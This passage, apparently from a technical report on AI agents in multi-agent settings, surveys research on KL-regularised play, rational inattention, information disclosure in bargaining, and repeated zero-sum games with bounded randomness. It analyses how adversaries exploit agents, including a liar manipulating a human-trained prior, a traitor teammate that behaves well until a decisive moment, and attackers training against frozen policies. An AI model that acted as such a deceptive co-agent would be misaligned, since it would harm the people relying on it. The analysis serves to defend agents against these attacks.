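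Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022) therefore used human play as the reference in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They first trained a network to imitate human players. Their method, piKL, then searches for moves with a high payoff but penalises departures from the imitation policy. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as imitation did and played much better.

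An agent may need to play better than the people it is modelling. A later system, Diplodocus, therefore uses several penalty strengths to predict how players will behave, but applies only a weak penalty to its own moves. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Both had higher average scores than anyone else who played more than two games.

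This is good evidence that a human reference helps an agent play with strangers. The participants were unfamiliar to the agents and were trying to win, which makes the test more demanding than self-play. But none of them trained for millions of steps against a frozen copy of Diplodocus, so the tournament does not measure how exploitable the agent is.

### What a bad reference can do

The limit on possible gains depends on the reference as well as on the temperature. If the reference gives the best action a* a probability of ρ(a*), the earlier argument becomes

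gain from deviating ≤ τ·log(1/ρ(a*))

If people take the best action only once in 1,000 games, the limit is 6.9τ. If the reference never takes it, there is no limit, and an agent with this penalty will never take the action, no matter how valuable it is. This could happen when an opponent uses a strategy no one has tried and the only good reply is one people have never needed.

A human reference can also carry over people's trust in one another. In full Diplomacy, where players can talk, suppose an opponent writes, "Thanks for agreeing to leave Munich." In most human games, that message follows a real agreement, so an imitation policy might respond by leaving 95% of the time. Now suppose a liar sends it when there was no agreement, and staying is worth 0.2 more than leaving. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent with this reference still leaves 72% of the time, compared with 12% for an agent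 with a uniform reference.

Lowering the temperature to 0.05 reduces the first figure to 26%, but also lets the agent depart further from human play when its partner is honest. The designer could instead use a reference that ignores messages and imitates only human moves. The liar could then influence the agent only by changing the agent's estimate of what each move is worth, but the agent would have no customary way to respond to a real agreement.

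## A manager and a buyer who do not learn everything

In the previous sections, a designer limited an agent's information, and the other agents either knew nothing about the limit or learned to attack it. Economists model people who cannot read every contract or watch every employee, when the people they deal with know this and adjust their prices, offers or work. These models therefore test the last of the three exceptions to Good's theorem, in which an agent can gain because others react to what it does not know. The inattentive side gains in some of these models and loses heavily in others.

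### Paying for each bit

The economist Christopher Sims developed the standard model, rational inattention, in papers from 1998 onwards. A decision-maker doesn't know the payoff of each action, but can observe a signal before choosing. She can pick any signal, such as one that is precise about one action and reveals nothing about the others. As with an information penalty, each bit she learns reduces her payoff by a fixed amount, roughly as if she were asking a series of yes-or-no questions and losing the same amount for each.

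Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how she behaves when she chooses from a list of actions. She never wants two different signals that lead to the same action, because she would be paying for a distinction she doesn't use. The signal therefore amounts to a recommendation, and the chance that she takes action i is

P(i | payoffs) = p_i·e^(v_i/λ) / Σ_j p_j·e^(v_j/λ)

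Here v_i is the payoff of action i, λ is the price of information, and p_i is the probability, before she learns anything, that she will take action i. This is the previous section's formula for a KL penalty, with her own average behaviour as the reference. She also chooses the p_i, which must equal the average choice probabilities that the formula gives.

For example, suppose an agent can rely on a partner or work alone. Relying on an honest partner yields 1, relying on a dishonest one yields 0, and working alone yields 0.5. Let λ be 0.25 per natural unit of information, or about 0.17 per bit. If half of all partners are honest, p is one half for each action, and the odds of relying on an honest partner are e^(0.5/0.25), or 7.4 to 1.

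| Share of partners who are honest | Agent relies on an honest partner | Agent relies on a dishonest partner |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 80% | 98% | 53% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% |

Once more than about 88% of partners are honest, the agent stops checking and relies on everyone. This is the best policy on average, but it means the agent never catches a dishonest partner.

A co-agent can also influence what the agent learns by adding an option. In an example from Matějka and McKay, the agent always takes a safe action and ignores a second action that gives a good result only in an unlikely situation. Then a third action is added, which brings a large gain in the likely situation and an equally large loss in the unlikely one. This makes it worth finding out which situation has arisen, and the agent then sometimes takes the second action.

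The exact formula depends on measuring the cost by entropy. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other measures lead to other choice rules. Sims's 2003 version sets the limit differently, giving the decision-maker a fixed capacity instead of a cost per bit, so she cannot attend more closely when the stakes rise.

### A manager who watches output or effort

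These formulas apply to one person facing fixed payoffs. *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (Mu, Zheng and Trott, 2022) uses reinforcement learning to study a manager whose employees respond to her inattention.

In the simplest version, the manager announces how pay will depend on output, and one employee then chooses how hard to work. As it became harder for the manager to attend to output, pay depended less on output and profit fell. The employee sometimes gained, but only over a limited range of difficulty, because a manager who ignored output completely would do best to pay nothing.

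Mu and colleagues also tried replacing the information cost with a bonus for randomness. When the bonus was large, the manager earned less than if she had paid nothing. An inattentive manager can pay everyone the same low wage at no information cost, but a bonus for randomness pushes her to set wages at random, and these can be far too high.

The main experiment has four workers and usually lasts five rounds. Each worker has one of five levels of ability, which the manager cannot see. In each round, she sets an hourly wage for each worker, who then chooses hours and effort:

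output = hours × (ability + effort)

Effort makes work more unpleasant and doesn't raise the worker's pay in that round. But it raises output per hour, which makes the worker look more able and may lead to a higher wage in the next round.

The manager sees everyone's hours and the team's total output without penalty. She incurs one penalty for information about each worker's output and another for information about their effort. Mu and colleagues implement this by passing each kind of observation through its own information bottleneck. Another network stores what she has seen and sets the wages. She learned to study each worker's output most closely in the first round, since the workers' ability does not change and she could use the information for the rest of the episode.

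The two kinds of inattention had nearly opposite effects:

| What became costly to observe | Wages | Effort | Workers' average welfare | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker's output | Higher on average and more equal | No general rise reported | Higher | Lower |
| Each worker's effort | Little change | Higher | Lower | Higher |

When the manager could not easily tell able workers from less able ones, she paid them similar wages. She also raised the average wage, apparently because underpaying an able worker costs her more than overpaying a less able one. The least able workers gained and the most able lost. Workers put in more hours when their wages are higher, so hours shifted towards people who produced less, and total output fell.

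When the manager sees only output and not effort, the workers compete by working harder. Suppose one worker has an ability of 1 and another an ability of 2. The first can add one unit of effort and produce as much per hour as the second. The second can then add a unit of effort to stay ahead. The manager can again tell them apart and pays them what she did before, but each now produces one more unit per hour. Each has a reason to make the extra effort, though both would be better off if neither did.

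Workers therefore gain and the manager loses when her inattention hides the differences she bases their wages on, but workers do not gain if she can still compare their output and they have to compete to look capable. If output and effort are both hard to observe, this competition largely disappears, because extra effort no longer improves a worker's reputation.

Within an episode, knowing a worker's effort helps the manager judge that worker's ability, so she has a reason to look even if she has decided to ignore effort. Workers who expect her to look have less reason to inflate their output. Ignoring effort therefore benefits her only if she really incurs a penalty for looking and the workers have learned this.

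Mu and colleagues trained the manager and the workers together, so the wages she set already allowed for inflated output. Their results therefore describe what happens after both sides have adjusted, which differs from the adaptive attacks in the earlier sections. If a manager trained only with workers who could not disguise their ability, and her policy was then frozen, she might pay far too much to the first worker who could.

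### A buyer who gains by knowing less

A buyer facing a single seller can gain from not knowing exactly what an item is worth to her, even if finding out would take no effort. Suppose the item costs the seller nothing, and its value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller names a price, and the buyer accepts if her estimate of the value is at least that high.

If the buyer knows the value exactly, she buys at price p with probability 1 − p. The seller's profit, p(1 − p), is highest at a price of 0.5, where it is 0.25. She buys half the time and gains 0.25 on average when she does, so her surplus is 0.125. If she knows nothing, her estimate is always 0.5. The seller charges 0.5, and her surplus is zero.

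Now suppose she learns only whether the value is above some threshold c. Her estimate is c/2 with probability c, and (1 + c)/2 with probability 1 − c. The seller has two sensible prices:

- At c/2, she always buys, and his profit is c/2.
- At (1 + c)/2, she buys only after good news, and his profit is (1 − c)(1 + c)/2, or (1 − c²)/2.

The lower price is at least as profitable when c ≥ 1 − c², or when c is at least (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. At the lower price, her surplus is (1 − c)/2, so she wants the smallest threshold c that satisfies this condition. With c = 0.618, the price is 0.309 and her surplus is 0.191.

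The seller is indifferent between the two prices at exactly that threshold, so the result assumes that he picks the one the buyer prefers. This assumption matters little, because with a threshold of 0.62 he strictly prefers the lower price of 0.31, and she still gets 0.19.

She buys whether the news is good or bad, so the information never changes her decision. It still helps her, because the seller would lose 62% of his sales if he charged the higher price. The seller also does better than when she knows the value exactly, with a profit of 0.309 instead of 0.25, because she always buys. But 31% of the time she pays more than the item is worth to her.

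Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, found which of all possible kinds of information is best for the buyer. In this example, it spreads her estimates between about 0.204 and 0.87 so that she buys at any price p in that range with probability 0.204/p. Every price in the range then earns the seller 0.204. If he picks the lowest, she always buys, and her surplus is 0.296, more than twice what she gets with full information.

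Total surplus cannot exceed the item's average value of 0.5, so the buyer does best when trade always happens and the seller's profit is as low as possible. If no price earns him more than π, the chance that her estimate is s or higher is at most π/s. A low π therefore forces her estimates down, but they must still average 0.5. This requirement alone rules out a profit below about 0.187. The actual minimum is slightly higher because her estimates cannot be more spread out than the true values.

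This optimum relies more heavily on the seller's goodwill, since he earns just as much by charging 0.87, which would leave her with nothing.

### When the seller cannot see what she learns

Roesler and Szentes's result depends on the assumption that the seller knows what kind of signal the buyer has before he sets his price, though not what she learned from it. Suppose the price is already 0.309 and she can secretly find out the exact value. She can then refuse whenever the value is below 0.309, which raises her surplus from 0.191 to 0.239. With the price fixed, Good's theorem applies again and she gains by looking. A seller who expects her to look will charge 0.5, which brings her surplus back to 0.125.

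In *Learning Before Trading*, Ravid, Roesler and Szentes (2021) study a buyer who learns in private and pays for what she learns. Paying for information makes her worse off, even when the price is tiny.

In their model, the seller cannot settle on one fixed price while the buyer keeps learning. If he did, she would pay only to find out whether to buy, so she would have two possible estimates of the good's value, one after good news and one after bad. He would then charge one of those two amounts. She would always buy at the lower price and gain nothing from buying at the higher one, so in either case the information would be useless and she would stop paying for it. The seller therefore has to vary his price unpredictably to give her a reason to learn.

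As the cost of learning falls towards zero, the price approaches 0.715. The buyer purchases only 28.5% of the time, and her surplus is about 0.04. Her estimates have the same distribution as in Roesler and Szentes's optimum, but the price is near the top of their range instead of at the bottom. At 0.715, she can tell from her signal whether the value is above the price, so she has no reason to learn more.

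| What the buyer learns | Price | Buyer's surplus | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The exact value | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Whether the value exceeds 0.618, and the seller knows this | 0.309 | 0.191 | 0.309 |
| Roesler and Szentes's optimum, and the seller knows this | 0.204 | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| Whatever she chooses in private, at almost no cost | 0.715 | 0.04 | 0.204 |

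A buyer who already knows the value therefore does about three times as well as one who could learn it for almost nothing. Ravid and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why experienced traders get better terms than novices, and cite evidence that investors who trade bonds more often get better prices for the same bond on the same day. That evidence fits their theory, but frequent traders may also be better at bargaining or more valuable as customers.

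### Bargaining power from inattention

So far the buyer has always seen the price clearly. In *Ultimatum Bargaining with Rational Inattention* (Ravid, 2020), it takes her effort to learn both the item's quality and the offer, as when the offer is a long contract. The seller knows the quality and makes one offer. If attention took no effort, he would charge the full value and she would gain nothing.

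With costly attention, she may accept a bad offer or refuse a good one, but she is less likely to accept as the price rises. Under Matějka and McKay's formula, her odds of accepting fall by a factor of 2.7 each time the price rises by λ. If she accepts with probability β, the seller's most profitable price satisfies

price = λ / (1 − β)

because a higher price would lose him more in refused offers than it would bring in.

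In Ravid's model, the buyer's information cost is an average over the offers she expects, so noticing an offer that the seller never makes costs her nothing. She could therefore hold him to a very low price by threatening to spot any overcharge. Ravid rules this out by requiring her behaviour to remain sensible if the seller occasionally makes an offer by mistake, which makes such threats costly.

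Suppose the item is worth 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. Solving for the best choices of both sides gives these results, with the buyer's attention cost already subtracted from her payoff:

| λ | Price when worth 0.5 | Price when worth 1 | Offers refused | Buyer's payoff | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0% | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 15% | 0.004 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 42% | 0.006 | 0.45 |
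| Above about 0.79 | No trade | No trade | 100% | 0 | 0 |

As in Ravid's general result, the buyer overpays for low quality, underpays for high quality and comes out ahead on average. But her gain is tiny in this example. Most of the seller's loss comes from refused offers, which benefit neither side.

The buyer does much better if the seller can make further offers after a refusal. An earlier working paper, Ravid (2018), *Bargaining with Rational Inattention*, shows that when offers are frequent and attention takes almost no effort, the buyer's surplus approaches half the difference between the average quality and the lowest, which is 0.125 in the example above. The seller is tempted to lower his price after each refusal, and because the buyer expects this, she is less willing to accept a high one. In the same model, letting her see the quality without any effort reduces both her surplus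 and the total surplus.

In Ravid's model, the seller never sees what the buyer pays attention to, so these results don't need the assumption that Roesler and Szentes make. The seller only has to know that attention is costly for the buyer. If it were not costly, as Ravid notes, the buyer would learn everything and lose her bargaining power. A buyer who only claims to be inattentive has the same problem, because she would still read the contract in private. For a software agent, the equivalent of a real attention cost would be a design that leaves out the relevant input and that the other side can inspect.

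### Sellers who profit from confusion

Inattention can also have the opposite effect. In the earlier example, 80% of the agent's potential partners are honest. When checking costs 0.25 per unit, the agent accepts a dishonest partner 53% of the time. If the cost rises to 0.5, the agent stops checking and always accepts a dishonest partner. Dishonest partners therefore gain by making the whole market harder to understand. They could not gain by complicating only their own offers, because the agent could then avoid complicated offers.

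An adversary can mislead an inattentive agent by providing more information. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, study a sender who decides what an inattentive receiver can learn. A sender who wants the receiver to choose well keeps messages simple to focus the receiver's attention on what matters, while a sender with opposed interests does better with detailed messages that lead the receiver to make mistakes. For example, a lender might disclose every fee in a 60-page contract and rely on borrowers to miss the one that matters. Requiring co-agents to disclose more would not protect an agent against this tactic.

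But sellers do not always benefit from complexity. *Monopoly, Product Quality, and Costly Information* (2022) considers a seller who offers versions of a product at different qualities and prices. When learning is costly enough for buyers, in a sense the paper defines precisely, the seller gains nothing by offering more than two options. In *Competing for Consumer Inattention* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Rozen, 2014), shoppers buy several kinds of goods but can look for the best price in only a few markets. They miss some bargains, but market leaders lower their prices to keep shoppers from looking more closely, and on balance shoppers gain.

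Competition can protect an inattentive buyer in another way. *Competing to Commit* (Cusumano, Fabbri and Pieroth, 2024) extends Ravid's model to two sellers of the same item. If paying attention takes little enough effort, the buyer always buys and checks only which offer is better, not whether either is good value. This works while the sellers are trying to undercut each other. If they collude, they can raise both prices together, and she can't detect the increase by comparing the offers. The ablated message ensemble had a similar weakness when apparently independent peers shared the same mistake.

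Cusumano and colleagues also found that, over a range of high attention costs, the sellers earn more by competing than by colluding, because the buyer expects colluding sellers to overcharge her and so refuses more often. This is also why the seller in Ravid's model has no reason to confuse the buyer. Raising her attention cost from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers his profit from 0.65 to 0.45, because she knows he would overcharge her if she accepted offers blindly.

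By contrast, the agent with 80% honest partners faces the same share of honest partners whether or not it checks, so relying on all its partners yields 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for working alone. Confusion therefore leads it to accept more partners, which benefits the dishonest minority. If working alone yielded 0.9, confusion would lead it to refuse more. In that case, doubling the cost of checking would reduce a dishonest partner's chance of being accepted from 1.9% to 1.0%, but would also reduce an honest partner's chance from 51% to 7%.

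## Repeated zero-sum games: hiding what one knows, and being too predictable

The buyer in the previous section gained from knowing less because the seller responded with a lower price, and a sale benefits them both. A two-player zero-sum game has no such shared benefit, so extra information never lowers a player's equilibrium payoff, even when the opponent knows the player has it.

In such a game, a player's equilibrium payoff is called its value, and it is the most that the player can guarantee:

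value = max over the player's policies of (min over the opponent's policies of the expected payoff)

The minimum already allows for an opponent that knows the player's policy and replies as harmfully as possible. Extra information only adds to the policies the player can choose from, because the player can always ignore it. The opponent's options stay the same, so the maximum cannot fall. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* shows that this also holds when both players have private information. It also proves a converse, that any function of the players' information with this property and a certain kind of concavity is the value of some zero-sum game, so zero-sum games share no other general property of this kind.

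So one exception to Good's theorem, in which an agent suffers because others react to what it knows, does not apply here. The masked runner's contest with the blocker is zero-sum, so a mask cannot raise the win rate that a perfectly trained runner could guarantee. If masking helps a real runner against its worst opponent, it must be because training left the runner with bad responses to what it saw.

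The argument fails when the players' interests are only partly opposed. Suppose Ann and Bob bet on a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Ann guesses aloud, then Bob guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, Bob names the colour Ann didn't, and each gets $3 on average. When both have seen it, both name its colour and each gets $2. Ann also gets only $2 if she alone sees the card, because Bob knows she has seen it and copies her. If she could look in secret, Bob would still name the other colour and she would get $6 every time.

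*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) describes a class of games in which everyone benefits from more information. In these games, one set of payoffs is best for all the players, as in a team that shares a single reward. Information is therefore most likely to hurt its holder in games between pure conflict and pure teamwork.

### When only one player knows the payoffs

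A player may benefit from hiding information even when having it cannot hurt them. In the 1960s, the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied zero-sum games that repeat many times, where only one player knows the payoffs. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) describes their model. Chance picks one of several payoff tables, with probabilities that both players know, but only the informed player learns which table was picked. The table stays the same for the whole game. In each round, the players move at the same time and then see each other's moves, but the uninformed player does not see the payoffs. Both players care about their long-run average payoff.

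Renault's simplest examples have two equally likely tables. To picture one of them, imagine a robot that knows which of two sites, A or B, holds ore. Each round, the robot visits one site and a rival blocks one. The ore never runs out, and the rival sees where the robot goes but not what it finds. The robot's payoffs are:

| | Rival blocks B | Rival blocks A |
|---|---|---|
| Robot visits A | 1 if the ore is at A, otherwise 0 | 0 |
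| Robot visits B | 0 | 1 if the ore is at B, otherwise 0 |

In a one-round game, the robot should go straight to the ore. The rival has to guess, so the robot earns 1/2 on average. In a longer game, that visit reveals the location, and the rival blocks the site in every later round, so the robot's long-run average is 0.

Suppose the robot instead tosses a coin each round to decide where to go. It visits the right site only half the time, but the rival learns nothing from its moves and can do no better than block each site half the time. The robot earns 1/4 every round, whereas going straight to the ore earns 1/2 in total, so tossing the coin earns more in any game of more than two rounds. If the robot knows when the game will end, it can toss the coin until the last round and then go straight to the ore.

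Negating the payoffs reverses the conclusion. Suppose one of two sites has a working trap, and the robot knows which. Each round, the rival arms the trap at one site, and the robot loses 1 if it visits the site with the working trap while that trap is armed. The robot loses 1/4 per round on average if it ignores its knowledge and tosses a coin, but nothing if it always visits the safe site. Always visiting the safe site immediately reveals to the rival which site is safe, but the rival can't use that knowledge to make the robot lose.

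### How much to reveal

In another of Renault's examples, both extremes do badly. The first number in each cell is the informed player's payoff in state A, and the second is its payoff in state B:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 or 0 | 0 or 4 | 2 or −2 |
| Bottom | 4 or 0 | 0 or 4 | −2 or 2 |

If the informed player reveals the state, the opponent chooses Middle in state A and Left in state B, and the informed player earns 0. If it reveals nothing, the opponent chooses Right, where the payoffs of the two states cancel out, and the informed player again earns 0.

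The informed player's best policy is to pick a row at random at the start and play it every round, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B. An opponent that sees Top then thinks state A is 75% likely. Given that belief, Top yields an average of 3 against Left and 1 against Middle or Right, so the informed player averages at least 1 per round. Bottom works the same way with the states swapped. The choice of row reveals only 0.19 bits of the informed player's 1 bit of information about the state.

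Aumann and Maschler's concavification theorem gives the right amount to reveal in any game of this kind. Let p be the probability that the opponent assigns to state A, and let u(p) be what the informed player can guarantee per round if it ignores its knowledge. The long-run value of the game is cav u(p), where cav u is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. On a graph, it looks like a string stretched tight over the top of the curve. With two states,

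cav u(p) = max of λ·u(p₁) + (1 − λ)·u(p₂), where λ·p₁ + (1 − λ)·p₂ = p

The informed player can move the opponent's belief from p to p₁ or p₂, as long as the two average out to p. After that, it plays without using its private information.

| Game, with even odds | Reveal nothing | Reveal everything | Long-run value | Bits revealed by the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ore | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
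| Traps | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three columns | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.19 |

No single limit on bits would suit all three games, because the right amount depends entirely on what the opponent could do with the information.

The proof that the informed player cannot do better tracks the opponent's belief. Suppose the opponent knows the informed player's policy, updates its belief after every move, and plays as well as it can given that belief. The informed player gains from its knowledge only when its behaviour in the true state differs from what the opponent expects. Renault shows that the expected size of this difference equals the expected change in the opponent's belief. The squares of all the changes in p add up to at most p(1 − p) on average, so the belief eventually almost stops changing. From then on, the informed player acts almost as if it knew nothing.

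This also limits what the informed player can gain in a game of T rounds. The value per round is never below cav u(p), and exceeds it by at most

M × (sum over states of √(p_k(1 − p_k))) / √T

where M is the largest payoff in absolute size and p_k is the initial probability of state k. In the ore game, the robot can average at most 0.35 over 100 rounds and 0.26 over 10,000. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) looks at games in which the long-run advantage is zero. The informed player's total winnings there grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, because its past actions keep giving its information away.

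The theorem assumes that the informed player knows what its opponent believes. *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* shows that without this assumption, the game generally has no value, meaning that the most one player can guarantee itself is less than the lowest payoff to which the other can hold it. The same can happen when each player knows something the other doesn't. In one of Renault's examples, a player can guarantee itself only −1/4, while its opponent can hold it only to 0. Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) find a similar gap when the players care about some long-run measure other than the average payoff, although the formula for what the informed player can guarantee still holds. In games with such a gap, an attacker that trains against a frozen policy has an advantage that no choice of policy can remove.

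### The player that does not know

In the ore game, the rival faces a better-informed adversary, the robot. If the rival limited what it observes by ignoring the robot's moves, the robot could go to the ore every round and find it unblocked half the time. The robot would then earn 1/2 per round instead of 1/4, so masking would double the rival's losses.

The rival must therefore react to the robot, but updating a belief about where the ore is requires knowing the robot's policy. As Renault explains, Kohlberg showed in 1975 that the uninformed player can do without this. His method uses a theorem by David Blackwell about steering several running averages at once. In the ore game, it comes to this:

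1. For each site, the rival keeps a score, which is the share of rounds so far in which the robot visited that site and found it unblocked.
2. If neither score is above 1/4, the rival blocks either site.
3. If one score is above 1/4, the rival blocks that site.
4. If both are, it blocks each with a probability proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds 1/4.

Wherever the ore is, the robot's expected average is at most 1/4 + 2/√T, or 0.27 after 10,000 rounds. The StarCraft teams that inferred which teammate was hostile could lose to a traitor that behaved well until a decisive moment. The rival's rule avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on judging what kind of robot the rival faces. But it needs many rounds and a game in which no single round matters much.

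### Too little randomness

The robot's coin flip protects it only because the rival cannot predict the result. If the robot alternated between the sites, its moves would still reveal nothing about where the ore is, but the rival would always block its next move and the robot would earn 0. An agent that ignores what it knows must therefore randomize to stay safe.

Neyman and Okada (2000), in *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy*, study games in which one player is limited to an average of γ bits of randomness per round and its opponent has no limits. They measure randomness by strategic entropy, which is the uncertainty, in bits, that a player's policy creates about the course of the game, maximised over the opponent's deterministic policies. If the player's moves are independent from round to round, its strategic entropy is the sum of the entropies of those moves.

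Let U(γ) be the most that the player can guarantee in a single round with at most γ bits. Neyman and Okada prove that the most it can guarantee per round approaches cav U(γ) as the number of rounds grows. Aumann and Maschler's theorem uses the same construction, but here the player divides its rounds into two kinds instead of splitting the opponent's beliefs.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One of them, here the agent, wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the agent has an average of half a random bit per round. If it uses the same amount in every round, it can show heads 89% of the time and tails 11%, and an opponent that always shows tails holds it to an average of −0.78. If it instead tosses a fair coin every other round and shows heads in between, it does better, even against an opponent that knows which rounds are random. It breaks even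 on average in the random rounds and loses the rest, for an overall average of −0.5.

A little randomness gives very little protection because entropy rises steeply at first as the chance of tails increases from 0. The first half-bit moves that chance from 0 to 11%, and the second moves it from 11% to 50%. No other schedule does better than −0.5, because in each round the opponent can hold the player to U of the randomness used in that round, and the average of these values is never above cav U of the average randomness.

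A fixed stock of randomness eventually runs out. A program that draws 256 random bits at the start and derives all its moves from them can guarantee no more than −0.9997 per round over a million rounds of matching pennies against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the program uses a good cryptographic generator, a real opponent cannot feasibly work out the bits from its moves. Weaker sources of randomness are more worrying. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) notes that true randomness may be unavailable and that people are bad at producing sequences that look random.

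### Opponents with more memory

If the opponent's computing power is also limited, the outcome depends on how much more it has than the agent. Game theorists often model limited computing power with finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. A machine with one state repeats the same move forever, while one with two states can alternate between moves or copy the opponent's last move.

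In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) studies games in which each player chooses a finite automaton at random and the two automata then play each other indefinitely. He proves that a player whose automaton has n states can secure nearly the full value of the game unless the opponent's automaton has exponentially more states. An opponent with n² or n¹⁰ states therefore gains nothing from the extra states in the limit as n grows.

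The smaller player defends itself by drawing n moves at random with its equilibrium probabilities, storing one in each state, and repeating the sequence forever. The opponent can observe the sequence repeatedly but cannot store it. In each pass, the opponent's predictions depend only on its state at the start of the pass and the moves it has seen since. For any one starting state, the chance that these predictions fit the random sequence well shrinks exponentially with n. The opponent therefore needs exponentially many states before one of them is likely to predict the sequence well.

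An opponent with enough states can win as often as if it saw each move in advance. Ben-Porath describes a machine that stores a reply to every possible n-state machine, observes its opponent's moves until it has identified which one it faces, and then plays that reply. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, find that in matching pennies the opponent needs about 2^k states to beat a player with k states almost every round. That is roughly a million states against a player with 20 and 10^30 against one with 100, though the result is exact only in the limit. The threshold is also gradual, since an opponent with about 1.999^k states already wins nearly every round.

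Neyman and Spencer's machine can beat a smaller player without identifying it. The machine plays through a very long list of random sequences, each slightly longer than k moves, until one happens to beat almost every move the smaller player makes. Because the smaller player has only k states, it must return to an earlier state during that sequence. If the machine then keeps repeating the moves it made between the two visits, the smaller player must keep repeating its own, and it keeps losing for the rest of the game.

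How long the smaller player stays safe depends on the entropy of its choice of machine. According to Neyman and Okada, a machine drawn at random from those with k states has at most on the order of k·log k bits of strategic entropy. In games with many more than k·log k rounds (about 10,000 for 1,000 states), a large enough opponent can therefore hold the player to what it could guarantee without randomness. Neyman and Spencer mention a conjecture that the player is safe in much shorter games, however large its opponent.

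Limits on recall lead to similar conclusions. A player with a recall of n rounds can react only to the last n rounds. Lehrer (1988) studied games between such players in *Repeated games with stationary bounded recall strategies*, and Ben-Porath reports that an opponent gains nothing in the limit from longer recall unless it is exponentially longer.

The two kinds of limit still differ in what a player can remember. In Ben-Porath's example, a player cooperates as long as its opponent does. If the opponent betrays it in the first round, it retaliates forever. After any later betrayal, it starts afresh once the opponent cooperates again. A three-state machine can follow this policy, but no player with bounded recall can, because it would eventually forget the first round.

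Several opponents can be more dangerous than one. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* shows that opponents punishing a player with limited recall may be able to coordinate their moves. Their coordination is at most proportional to the ratio of their recall to the player's.

### Unpredictable without looking

The fair coin and the stored random sequence both ignore the opponent's moves. *On finite strategy sets for finitely repeated zero-sum games* (2003) shows that if a player in a finitely repeated zero-sum game may randomise over only K deterministic policies, it can play optimally with K policies that all ignore the opponent's moves.

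The table compares six policies in matching pennies against an opponent with no limits:

| Policy | Bits used about the opponent's moves | Random bits per round | Guaranteed average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show heads | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Alternate heads and tails | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Copy the opponent's last move | Up to 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Show heads 89% of the time | 0 | 0.5 | −0.78 |
| Toss a fair coin every other round, otherwise show heads | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
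| Toss a fair coin every round | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Five of these policies use no information about the opponent, yet their guarantees range from the worst possible payoff to the value of the game. Copying the opponent uses information and does no worse than always showing heads. The amount of randomness and how the player spreads it over the rounds determine the guarantee here.

A limit on information can even make an agent more predictable. Once Ben-Porath's player has drawn its random sequence, it resembles the opening section's robot that reads a clock. It ignores its opponent, yet in matching pennies an information penalty such as MIR3's would penalise it for about one bit per round. The player could reduce the penalty by showing heads more often, but that would make it easier to beat. If it could toss a new coin each round, it would incur no penalty, and a larger machine would have no sequence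 to learn.

Flipping a coin only breaks even on average, even against an opponent that always shows heads. A player can do better by both watching its opponent and randomising. Renault describes no-regret strategies, which earn nearly as much as the best single action would have earned against the opponent's moves. In matching pennies, always playing heads or always playing tails would at least have broken even against those moves, so a no-regret player cannot lose much on average. Over 10,000 rounds, Renault's bound limits its expected loss to 0.04 per round against any opponent, including one that knows the strategy and adapts to it. Against an opponent that always shows heads, the same strategy wins at least 0.96 per round on average. The player can therefore use what it observes without becoming much easier to exploit.

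That guarantee takes the opponent's moves as given, which is harmless in matching pennies but not in games where the players could also help each other. A player who always defects in the prisoner's dilemma has no regret, because defecting earns more than cooperating against any moves its partner makes. But a partner who retaliates will also defect, and both will earn less than if they had cooperated.
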